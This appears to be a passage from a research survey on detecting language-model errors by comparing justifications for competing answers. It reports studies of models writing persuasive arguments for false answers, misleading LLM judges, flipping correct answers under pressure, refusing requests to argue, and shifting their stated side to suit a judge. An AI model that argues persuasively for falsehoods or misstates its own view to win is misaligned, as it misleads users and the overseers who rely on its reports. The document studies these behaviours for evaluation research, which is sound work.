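The last two columns show the best labelling for each answer. An if-then constraint is met whenever its "if" part is false. To call the claim true, the solver has to reject Kirk's place in *Star Trek*, which loses 0.8 from the score. To call it false, the solver has to break the link from the starship to *Star Wars*, which loses only 0.6, so it correctly answers "false". Counting reasons would have given "true" by two to one. Using the Vader reason with a belief weight of 0.5 and no deeper level would also have given "true", by 3.6 to 3.3.

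The starship reason does harm because it is true but irrelevant. In their main tests, Jung and colleagues replaced the link weights with a small entailment model, which compared every pair of statements and gave each entailment or contradiction a weight of 1. A good entailment model would find no link between commanding a starship and appearing in *Star Wars*. Using the entailment model raised GPT-3's accuracy from 65.6% to 72.5% on Com2Sense, one of their three sets of commonsense and factual claims.

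| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting, at most 18 reasons | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

These large gains show that structuring unreliable arguments can recover a right answer. Most of the benefit came from questioning the reasons. With one level of reasons, accuracy on Com2Sense was 61.3%, about the same as self-consistency. A second level raised it to 72.5%, and a third added nothing. Telling the model which answer to defend also helped, since accuracy fell to 68.4% without that instruction.

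The difference between the two totals, 0.2 in the Kirk example, could naturally serve as the strength gap. Jung and colleagues suggest scoring multiple-choice options by the weight of the constraints they satisfy, but they tested only accuracy on true-or-false claims. They also had people read the accepted statements behind 50 wrong answers. In 42% of these cases every statement was factual, so checking the statements one by one would not have flagged the answer. This happened partly because some questions had no clear-cut answer.

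### Building a proof for every option

A system can also choose the answer with the best-scoring proof. In *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), a model writes premises for each option, then scores how likely each premise is to be true and how likely the premises are to entail the option. The proof's score is the product of these numbers. For example, the model was unsure whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but confident that armour is metal and that metals conduct. If it gives the premises 0.95 and 0.98 and the inference 0.97, the proof scores 0.90. Entailer keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct confidence in the statement, and then tries to prove the premises in the same way.

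The model can also produce a proof of a false statement, such as that a rabbit has six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of the model to generate proofs of wrong answers to science questions, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in 3,673 of these proofs, and trained the final model on the labels.

Entailer scores each option separately, so evidence for one option can't count against another. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) addresses this with REFLEX, which puts the same model's statements about all the options into one network. In the paper's example, the model labels as true that giraffes give birth to live young and that spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders. It also labels as true that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give birth to live young. A solver like the one in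 maieutic prompting then finds the set of labels to reverse with the lowest total penalty, which changes the answer from spiders to giraffes.

REFLEX made the model's beliefs much more consistent. Among rules whose premises the model accepted, the share whose conclusion it also accepted rose from 86–88% before the repair to about 96% after it. But accuracy hardly changed on the three datasets (79.4% to 79.9%, 74.0% to 75.0%, and 80.2% to 80.0%). Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, and a false belief can lead the solver to reverse a correct one. For example, the model firmly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed its correct belief that deltas are not a reliable source of fresh water. False beliefs of this kind contributed to about 30% of the 50 errors that Kassner and colleagues examined, and missing rules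 contributed to another 30%.

Maieutic prompting may have gained more because GPT-3 started out much weaker, only 4 to 10 points above guessing, which left more slips for the solver to repair. It might help less with a current model whose remaining errors are mostly misconceptions.

### Testing whether the content matters

A system may read an explanation for every answer and still ignore the content of those explanations. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, tested for this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They trained a separate text generator to argue for each label, and another model to choose a label after reading the sentences and the explanations. They then replaced each explanation with one written for the same label but a different pair of sentences.

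When the explanations were shuffled, one version's accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so it can hardly have relied on their content. Kumar and Talukdar suggest that it recognised the type of explanation from its form, then judged the sentences directly. After they retrained the system with mismatched explanations as counterexamples, shuffling reduced its accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the new version did depend on the content.

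That dependence did not make the retrained system more accurate. It got 90.7% on the test set, while a model that used no explanations got 91.5%. On sentences from other kinds of text, the retrained system got 73% and the other model got 79%. The shuffling test would still be worth running on any judge of justifications, because a judge that gives shuffled arguments the same ratings is scoring something other than the arguments.

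### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

When the question is whether a claim is true, an argument against the claim is a justification for the answer "false". Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a model write a supporting and an attacking argument for each claim, then score both from 0 to 1. If there are several arguments on one side, with scores v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined strength is

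1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

Let s be the combined support, a the combined attack and b the claim's own starting score. The claim's final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a

b − b(a − s) if a > s

and the system calls the claim true if this exceeds 0.5. In one published example the support scores 0.85 and the attack 0.70. With a neutral b of 0.5, the final strength is 0.575. With a b of 0.7 it is 0.745.

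When b is 0.5, both lines reduce to 0.5 + 0.5(s − a). The final strength is then the difference between the two arguments' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Freedman and colleagues' results for this version therefore show how well choosing the better-scoring argument identifies the truth. The table averages their results over 22 combinations of model and dataset, covering common misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine.

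| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.9% |
| Stated confidence | 66.4% |
| Arguments only (b = 0.5) | 61.0% |
| Arguments, with stated confidence as b | 66.7% |

The arguments alone did worse than a direct answer in 21 of the 22 combinations. Ties count against the claim, which may explain part of the shortfall. Combined with stated confidence, the arguments added 0.3 points. GPT-4o, the strongest model, got 85% of the medical claims right when it answered directly and 74% from the arguments alone. These results give little support for the strength gap, at least when the model scores its own arguments one at a time.

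Freedman and colleagues stress the advantage of letting a person contest the result. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against it scored 0.9. A reader who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength.

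Combining the scores this way works poorly when a model can give many arguments. Ten arguments with a strength of 0.3 each combine to 0.97, so if each side has ten such arguments, both totals are close to 1 and barely differ. These tests avoided the problem by allowing one argument per side. Later papers change other parts of the design. *MArgE* (2025) pools arguments from several models, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) tries different confidence measures as argument scores, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a version with a weight on each link, which could reduce the effect of true but irrelevant arguments.

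Scoring arguments one at a time has the further problem that a model may give 0.8 to both sides. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, short for Adaptive Reasoning Trees, had a judge compare every supporting argument with every attacking one and pick the more persuasive. They turned the verdicts into strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results. It gives each argument a strength θ such that

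chance that argument i beats argument j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

ART averages θ with the argument's original score, then combines the arguments much as Freedman and colleagues do. With one argument per side and a single verdict, θ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. If both arguments originally scored 0.8, the winner's score becomes 0.9 and the loser's becomes 0.4.

The table averages accuracy over three sets of claims. The smaller models are two from the Llama family, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

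| Method | Four smaller models | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 59.2% | 79.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.4% | 80.1% |
| ART, each model judging its own arguments | 59.4% | 74.7% |
| ART, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 67.6% | – |

When the smaller models judged their own arguments, ART was no more accurate on average than answering directly. A stronger judge raised the average by 8 points. With that judge, comparing arguments in pairs also beat Freedman and colleagues' method of scoring each argument separately, which averaged 63.9%. But the judge was right 79.5% of the time when it answered the questions itself, so anyone with access to it would do better to ask it directly. The judge may also have relied on its own knowledge of the claims when comparing the arguments, which a shuffling test could reveal.

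Adding arguments per side generally helped ART a little or made no difference, but adding a second level of arguments cut its accuracy to between 50% and 63%. In maieutic prompting, the second level brought most of the benefit. One possible reason for the difference is that Jung and colleagues kept only the branches that ended in a statement the model judged consistently. ART can also prune branches, but it removes those whose comparisons fall below a confidence threshold, and a confident comparison can still favour a false argument.

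### From choosing answers to detecting errors

Most tests of these systems measure how often they choose the right answer, not how well their scores can be used to detect errors. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) comes closer to testing error detection, because its system can return "Uncertain" as well as "True" or "False".

Entailer's results suggest that its proofs could flag errors even though they did not raise accuracy. On one set of 500 science questions, the model's direct answer and the answer with the best-scoring proof were each right on 376 (75.2%). Tafjord and colleagues counted 51 questions where the direct answer was right and the proof-based answer was wrong. If that count comes from the same run, the proof-based answer must have been right and the direct answer wrong on another 51, since the totals are equal. Flagging every question where the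 two answers differ would then catch at least 51 of the 124 wrong direct answers, but would also flag 51 right ones. At least half of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about a quarter of all direct answers.

This method is limited because the model scores its own premises. Of the 51 questions where the proof led Entailer to a wrong answer, a third involved a false premise that the model scored as true, such as the claim that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water. In another fifth, a premise nearly repeated the answer, so the proof added little to the model's original assessment.

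## Experiments in which models argue for answers they rejected

Entailer, IBE-Eval and ART all score what an argument contains. A simpler method would be to observe how a model responds when told to defend an answer it has rejected. It might refuse, stop partway or write a worse argument than usual. If it did so mainly when its own answer was right, a complete argument of its usual quality for a rejected answer would be a sign that the chosen answer is wrong.

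### How often models refuse

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,052 questions spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects. For each wrong option, a prompt told the model to make the strongest possible case for it in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences, and to explain why every other option was wrong. The prompt didn't say that the option was wrong, so the model could detect this only from its own knowledge. In a separate conversation, the model answered the question normally. The table shows how often each model refused to write the argument.

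| Model | Refusals, questions it got right | Refusals, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

If refusals reflected knowledge, the first column would be much higher than the second. The largest difference is 6.2 points, for Qwen3.5 4B. Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more often on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% of requests.

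These differences are too small to be used to detect errors. A signal with only two values has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its rates on right and wrong answers. Treating a refusal as a sign that the chosen answer is right would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.53 for Qwen3.5 4B, the best case, and 0.50 for GPT-5.1.

Even the 6.2-point difference may be of little use to the user. All three named options were wrong, so when the model had missed a question, one of them was its own answer. Suppose Qwen3.5 4B refuses 12.3% of requests to defend a rejected answer and never refuses to defend its own. Its refusal rate on missed questions would then be two-thirds of 12.3%, or 8.2%, which would account for most of the drop from 12.3% to 6.1%. The user can learn from such refusals only which answer the model chose, which they already know.

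Nikeghbal and colleagues never asked models to argue for the right option. A real check for errors would, because the right option is among the rejected ones whenever the model is wrong. If models argue for that option more willingly than for other rejected answers, refusals are somewhat more informative about errors than the table suggests. This could make little difference for GPT-5.1, which will argue for almost any answer.

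A model's refusal rate seems to depend more on its training and the wording of the request than on its knowledge. The prompt in *Who Flips?* discouraged refusal by warning that any doubt or qualification would count as failure, and it let the model decline only with the fixed phrase "I am weak". A gentler prompt might have produced more refusals, but they would not necessarily depend on whether a claim was true. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) found that four frontier models refused to write fallacious replies to true claims 27.1% of the time and to false claims 25.5%.

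Several newer models rarely refuse to argue for something false. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports prompting ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 refused 3 times, and the other eight never refused.

The prompt in *Who Flips?* also banned hedging words such as "however" and "although". Hedging was the strongest predictor of the right answer in tests of IBE-Eval, and using it as a signal requires a prompt that lets the model hedge.

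### Giving up in conversation

A model that agrees to defend a false answer may still abandon it under questioning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned models one side of a two-option question and had them argue for it in conversation with a person for up to five minutes. Most of the questions were about physics, probability or logic. The models conceded in 8.0% of conversations when their assigned answer was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true.

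A concession is therefore strong evidence that the defended answer is false, but concessions are rare. Used as a yes-or-no signal, concession has an AUROC of about 0.54, because a model that doesn't concede could be defending either answer. A user could question a model about its chosen answer and flag the answer if the model concedes. That might catch some slips, but probably not misconceptions. The method also requires a whole conversation and someone who can ask good questions.

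### Showing the argument to the model that wrote it

Another possible signal is whether a model changes its answer after reading an argument for one it rejected. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed each model one of its own arguments for a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly, then asked again for the correct answer. They left out phrases such as "I think you're wrong" to separate the effect of the argument from social pressure. Some pressure may have remained, since the prompt asked what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning". They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, so models that reason before answering may change their answers at different rates.

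In one version, the argument had no stated author. In the other, the prompt stated that the model had written it in an earlier session. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer.

| Model | No stated author | "You wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
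| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Of the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B refused most often to argue for a wrong option, declining about 41% of requests. It was also the easiest to persuade to abandon a right answer, and nearly always did so when given an argument for a wrong one.

These rates limit how well a change of answer could detect errors. Even if Llama 3.1 8B changed all of its wrong answers, the AUROC could not exceed 0.51, because the model also changes nearly all of its right ones. For Qwen3.5 35B the limit is 0.91, and how close the model comes to it depends on how often it changes its wrong answers.

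Telling the models that they had written the argument raised the rate for all seven, by 7.1 points on average. The rate rose most for the two smaller Qwen models, by 18.7 and 15.0 points. A fair comparison of justifications should therefore leave out who wrote them, as T³ does by calling them possible explanations.

Making the arguments longer had little effect on average. The models changed 48.4% of their answers after one sentence and 50.2% after ten. Length mattered more for the two smaller Qwen models, whose rate of changed answers was about 10 percentage points higher after ten sentences than after one.

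Nikeghbal and colleagues also had the models read each other's ten-sentence arguments. The model that read the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%. Still, the models that were hardest to flip tended to write the most persuasive arguments for wrong answers. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that had changed the most models' answers. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments and Llama 3.1 8B had written 3.7%. Reading them raised the flip rate of Qwen3.5 9B from 45.8% to 69.4%. These results are a problem for the strength gap because they suggest that better models argue better for false answers as well as for true ones.

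### Moral disputes and elementary mathematics

The rates also varied widely by subject. Averaged over models and both versions of the prompt, the models gave up 20.9% of their right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Eight of the ten subjects with the lowest rates were in science, mathematics or computing. The rates for professional law (74.7%) and virology (69.2%) were among the highest.

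Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that mathematical questions have answers one can verify by deduction, whereas questions in the humanities leave more room for plausible arguments on both sides. The models also wrote arguments for wrong options more readily in the subjects where they changed their answers more. A check that treats a change of answer as a warning would therefore often raise false alarms in law and ethics. It would need a separate threshold for each subject, set using questions with known answers.

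The models were more likely to give up a right answer if their original response, written before they read any argument, was long or contained many hedging words. Assertive arguments were no more successful. Arguments that failed to change an answer contained, if anything, more words such as "clearly" and "definitely" than those that succeeded.

### Whether wrong answers are easier to change

*Who Flips?* tested only right answers, so it can't show whether a change of answer is a sign of error. Suppose GPT-5.1 gives up 23% of its right answers. If it also gives up 23% of its wrong answers, the changes carry no information about errors. If it gives up 70% of its wrong answers, using the changes to detect errors gives an AUROC of about 0.73.

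Kim and Khashabi made the missing comparison in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), using eight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They picked questions on which two models disagreed, then challenged one model with the other's answer, presented as a user's objection. The challenged model had been right in about half the cases. The table shows how often it adopted the rival answer. The last column is calculated from the averages, with that change counted as a sign of error.

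| Challenge | Model was wrong | Model was right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answer with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.61 |
| Rival answer alone | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.58 |
| "Are you sure?" and the rival answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.61 |
| "The answer should be" and the rival answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.59 |

Models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but this was a weak signal of error. The full argument separated wrong answers from right ones no better than a casual "Are you sure?" with no argument. In the more formal style of the first two rows, adding the reasoning slightly raised the AUROC, from 0.58 to 0.61.

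In practice the signal is probably weaker still. When the challenged model was wrong, Kim and Khashabi always took the challenge from a model that was right. The first column therefore shows how often models accept a true answer, and the second how often they accept a false one. When a model gets a four-option question wrong, two of the three arguments for rejected options also defend wrong answers, and the user doesn't know which one defends the right answer. The model that made the error also has to write that argument.

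When the models read both arguments side by side in a single prompt and picked the more accurate one, they abandoned 55.7% of their wrong answers and 31.1% of their right ones, averaged over the eight models. This difference of 24.6 points was the largest of any format and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. The result supports presenting the justifications together, as T³ does.

Kim and Khashabi also computed something close to a strength gap. In 319 of the cases with full reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments out of 25. The original argument scored 2.58 points higher on average when the model kept its answer, and 0.89 points lower when it switched. The gap predicted whether the model would switch answers, but they don't report whether it predicted that the model was wrong.

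A change of answer may also give the same information as the model's confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models opposing advice while hiding their first answer from them. Models became much less likely to switch once their initial confidence passed a certain level. If switches mostly reflect low confidence, measuring confidence directly takes less computation.

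### Arguments for and against a model's own view

A model may defend a rejected answer willingly but badly. Carro and colleagues tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using questions with no agreed answer. One question was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

To establish each model's own answers, the researchers asked it 300 questions five times each, took its most common answer to each question, and asked again in different words. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. The models then debated each other over three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the main format, each model argued both sides of every question.

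Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. They gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own view and one for debates in which it opposed it. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. They also won more often that way when they had no opponent and only answered the judge's questions.

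This is consistent with lies being harder to defend, but the judge's opinions could also explain it. On average, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters share most of their moral views, the side a debater believes in will tend to win even when both arguments are equally good. Making every model argue both sides gives a fair ranking of the models, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

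The advantage did not consistently rise or fall with a model's persuasive skill. In debates where the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument, it was fairly small both for o3, the most persuasive model, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two least persuasive.

When the models could choose which side to defend and knew nothing about the judge, they rarely argued against their own view. They argued against it much more often when the prompt described a judge likely to disagree with them. The side a model defends when trying to persuade someone is therefore an unreliable guide to what it believes.

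### How the measure of strength reverses the result

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It judged which argument was clearer, which was more relevant and which had better evidence, and on all three criteria it tended to pick the argument against the model's own view.

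Suppose a model believes a teacher should report a student for cheating, and its arguments for reporting win 70% of debates while its arguments for ignoring the cheating win 30%. The strength gap is then +0.4. But if the arguments for reporting win only 40% of comparisons for clarity, and the arguments for ignoring it win 60%, the gap by that measure is −0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, the answer would pass based on debate wins but be flagged based on clarity.

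The debate judge decided which side was right, so its own opinion could affect the verdict, while GPT-5-chat rated qualities of the writing. This difference in criteria may not explain the entire reversal, because the judges were also different models, and one read whole debates while the other read single arguments.

Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology. Lying takes effort, and liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, whose length and detail a reader may mistake for quality. They question how far this applies to language models. A simpler possibility is that an unpopular position needs more explanation. A case for lying about one's qualifications, for instance, has to supply reasons and examples, while the case against it is short.

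Error detection can still work if the gap's sign is reversed, because shifting every gap by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC. But if someone replaced each answer with the best-argued alternative, such a shift would cause them to discard many good answers. Questions without right answers can't show whether the gap differs between right and wrong answers.

### Writing a flaw and then looking for it

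If a model can recognise the flaws in its own argument for a false answer, it could also score its own justifications. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on twelve tasks of this general kind, covering 491 concepts, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one task, the prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer with confident but faulty reasoning. The prompt's example is that Venus is the closest planet to the Sun because its thick atmosphere traps the most heat. The model then reads the question and its own text, and replies yes or no to whether both the answer and the reasoning are wrong.

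The table shows how often the models agreed with the description they had written to. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the prompt asked for | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasoning | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% |

The 90% is limited evidence that models can judge justifications, because a model that knows Mercury is the closest planet can reject the text without examining the argument. The task that pairs a right answer with wrong reasoning is a better test. On that task, agreement ranged from 47% for GPT-5 to 100% for GPT-4o.

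The models did worst with incomplete reasoning. No outside judge checked the texts, so a model may have failed either to leave something out or to notice that something was missing. Omissions matter for the strength gap because an argument for a false answer can consist entirely of true statements. The case for Monroe as third president, for example, contained only true statements but left out the dates.

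Mancoridis and Hitzig counted a multiple-choice question only if the model had first answered it correctly. A model can use the same knowledge to plant an error on such a question and to find it later. The results are therefore encouraging for detecting slips, but they don't show that a model can find the flaw in an argument for a wrong answer it believes. A tendency to say "yes" could also have raised the scores, since agreement required a "yes" in all four tasks.

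The models refused 7.6% of the requests for reasoning. GPT-5.2, for instance, declined to give an "intentionally wrong explanation" of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. The prompt had specified that the explanation should be wrong, so refusing required no knowledge of exercise.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models more consistent with themselves over all twelve tasks repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had validated, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. On a consistency scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, a model that scored 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

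The pattern held across models but not across medical topics within any one model, so consistency could not show which topics a given model was likely to get wrong. With so few models, other differences between them may explain the link. Still, the pattern is a reason not to choose a judge for its consistency alone, because a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when it writes and when it judges will approve its own mistaken arguments.

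## How well model judges tell sound justifications from persuasive ones

The strength gap can be no more reliable than the judge that scores the justifications. In most of the systems described so far, that judge is a language model, which may score an argument higher because it reads well. Three papers from 2026 measure how serious this problem is, mostly by showing the judge one answer with one justification. They therefore test the scores used to calculate the gap rather than the gap itself.

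### A score balanced over four cases

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ask whether a justification helps its reader see if an answer is right. Counting correct verdicts would be a poor measure of this. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time and never catches an error. Zhu and colleagues instead collect two verdicts on each answer, one from the question and answer alone and one with the justification added. The truth and the first verdict define four cases:

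| Answer | First verdict | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Reveals the error |
| Wrong | Reject | Leaves the rejection in place |
| Right | Reject | Wins the judge over |
| Right | Accept | Leaves the acceptance in place |

The balanced score is the average, across the four cases, of the share of second verdicts that are correct. A judge that accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

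The experiment used 200 questions from each of five sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and TruthfulQA. The judges were three small commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge could write out its reasoning in up to 256 tokens before its first verdict, but had to give its second verdict immediately.

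They chose this uneven arrangement because it came closest to how people judged. Nineteen undergraduates, who had passed a placement test, assessed solutions to 40 competition problems, ten from each case. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. That difference, about 4 judgments out of 152, could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the justifications helped. The students and the model judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

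The model judges seemed to gain far more from the justifications. Their immediate verdicts were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the justification. But Zhu and colleagues had picked the 40 solutions so that about half of the immediate verdicts on the answer alone would be wrong. The judges also did just as well, at 85.0%, when they could think first and saw no justification. They reached 90.8% when they could think first and also saw the justification.

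### More accurate models, harder errors

Zhu and colleagues did not find that better models write justifications that make their remaining errors easier to see. The table gives their results on MMLU, averaged over the three judges. The last four columns show how often the second verdict was correct in each case.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
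|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 0.654 | 0.479 | 0.844 | 0.405 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.629 | 0.329 | 0.657 | 0.583 | 0.949 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.648 | 0.320 | 0.835 | 0.494 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 0.639 | 0.426 | 0.568 | 0.635 | 0.925 |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.198 | 0.899 | 0.988 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.590 | 0.166 | 0.353 | 0.853 | 0.987 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.563 | 0.052 | 0.275 | 0.932 | 0.995 |

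The least accurate model has the highest balanced score. The most worrying result is Grok-4's: after reading its justifications, the judges accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they had first rejected. They had less chance to think the second time, which may explain some of the reversals, but the same was true when they judged OLMo 2, and there they accepted only 16% of such answers.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker in mathematics. Qwen3 8B got 98% of the MATH500 questions right, so its scores for wrong answers are based on only about four errors. Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% right, had the highest balanced score on MATH500, 0.833. The MMLU figures are more reliable, since even DeepSeek-V3 made about 33 errors there.

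Zhu and colleagues also followed two of the small models, Tulu and OLMo 2, through their training. Both learned first from example responses, then from *preference training*, which teaches a model to write more like the preferred response in each pair. On GSM8K, preference training raised Tulu's accuracy from 66% to 82%. But the judges' success on wrong answers that they had first accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602, then recovered to 0.656 after the final stage of training. On MMLU, however, the same figure for Tulu rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.299.

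Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all of a model's text more fluent, which removes cues that would have revealed its errors. That is plausible, but the set of errors also changed, since Tulu got 34% of the GSM8K questions wrong before preference training and 18% after it. If training removed the errors that were easiest to catch, the rest would be harder to catch even if the writing had not changed. Comparing justifications only on questions that both versions got wrong would help separate the two explanations.

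After preference training, the judges more often accepted right answers that they had first rejected, for both models on all four datasets reported. They also accepted more wrong answers, but the balanced score fell only on GSM8K and rose on the other three.

### Accepting more of everything

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar shift in a more controlled experiment. They kept each answer fixed and changed only its explanation, so the set of errors stayed the same. Each of the 14 models they used as judges received a medical image, a chart or another picture, with a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 were right.

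| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Generic text with no specific content | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning from a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges became more accepting only when the text supported the answer at hand. Generic text and reasoning from a different question had no such effect, so the judges were reading the explanations. Persuasive techniques added nothing to this effect. Cai and colleagues tried 41 of them, including flattery, threats and expert endorsement, and the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect.

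To separate leniency from poor judgment, they used signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, wherever it sets its bar for acceptance. The measure is

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z is the inverse of Φ, the function in the earlier formula for AUROC. With no explanation, the average rates give d′ = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54. With a plain justification they give −0.53 + 1.15 = 0.62. If the judge's impressions follow bell curves of equal width, as the gaps did in that earlier model, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), which is about 0.65 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Cai and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each judge and found no clear average change, but the bar for acceptance dropped substantially.

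Applying the same calculation to the MMLU table, with the two columns for wrong answers averaged and the two for right answers averaged, gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72 for every model except Grok-4, which scores 0.63. On MMLU-Pro, the three larger models (Grok-4, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) do at least as well as most of the small ones. TruthfulQA is the only benchmark where all three score lower than the small models, at 0.65 to 0.68 compared with 0.71 to 0.74. Much of the apparent loss with stronger models therefore comes from leniency.

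If a judge is equally lenient toward all the justifications, the leniency cancels out in the strength gap, but it still affects a judge that accepts or rejects one answer at a time. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, however, explanations did not make the judges better at detecting errors on average, so removing the leniency would only return the judges to their performance without explanations.

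The judges' own knowledge and strong initial doubts only partly protected them from being persuaded to accept wrong answers. In a second test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly, yet persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to about 77%. In the main test, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once they saw a plausible explanation.

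The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. It rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, though Luna became more accepting of wrong answers on a separate set of images. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the main results may not apply to the same models when they reason at length. Ratings for wrong answers rose more when the answer and explanation came as a single block of text than when the prompt kept them apart.

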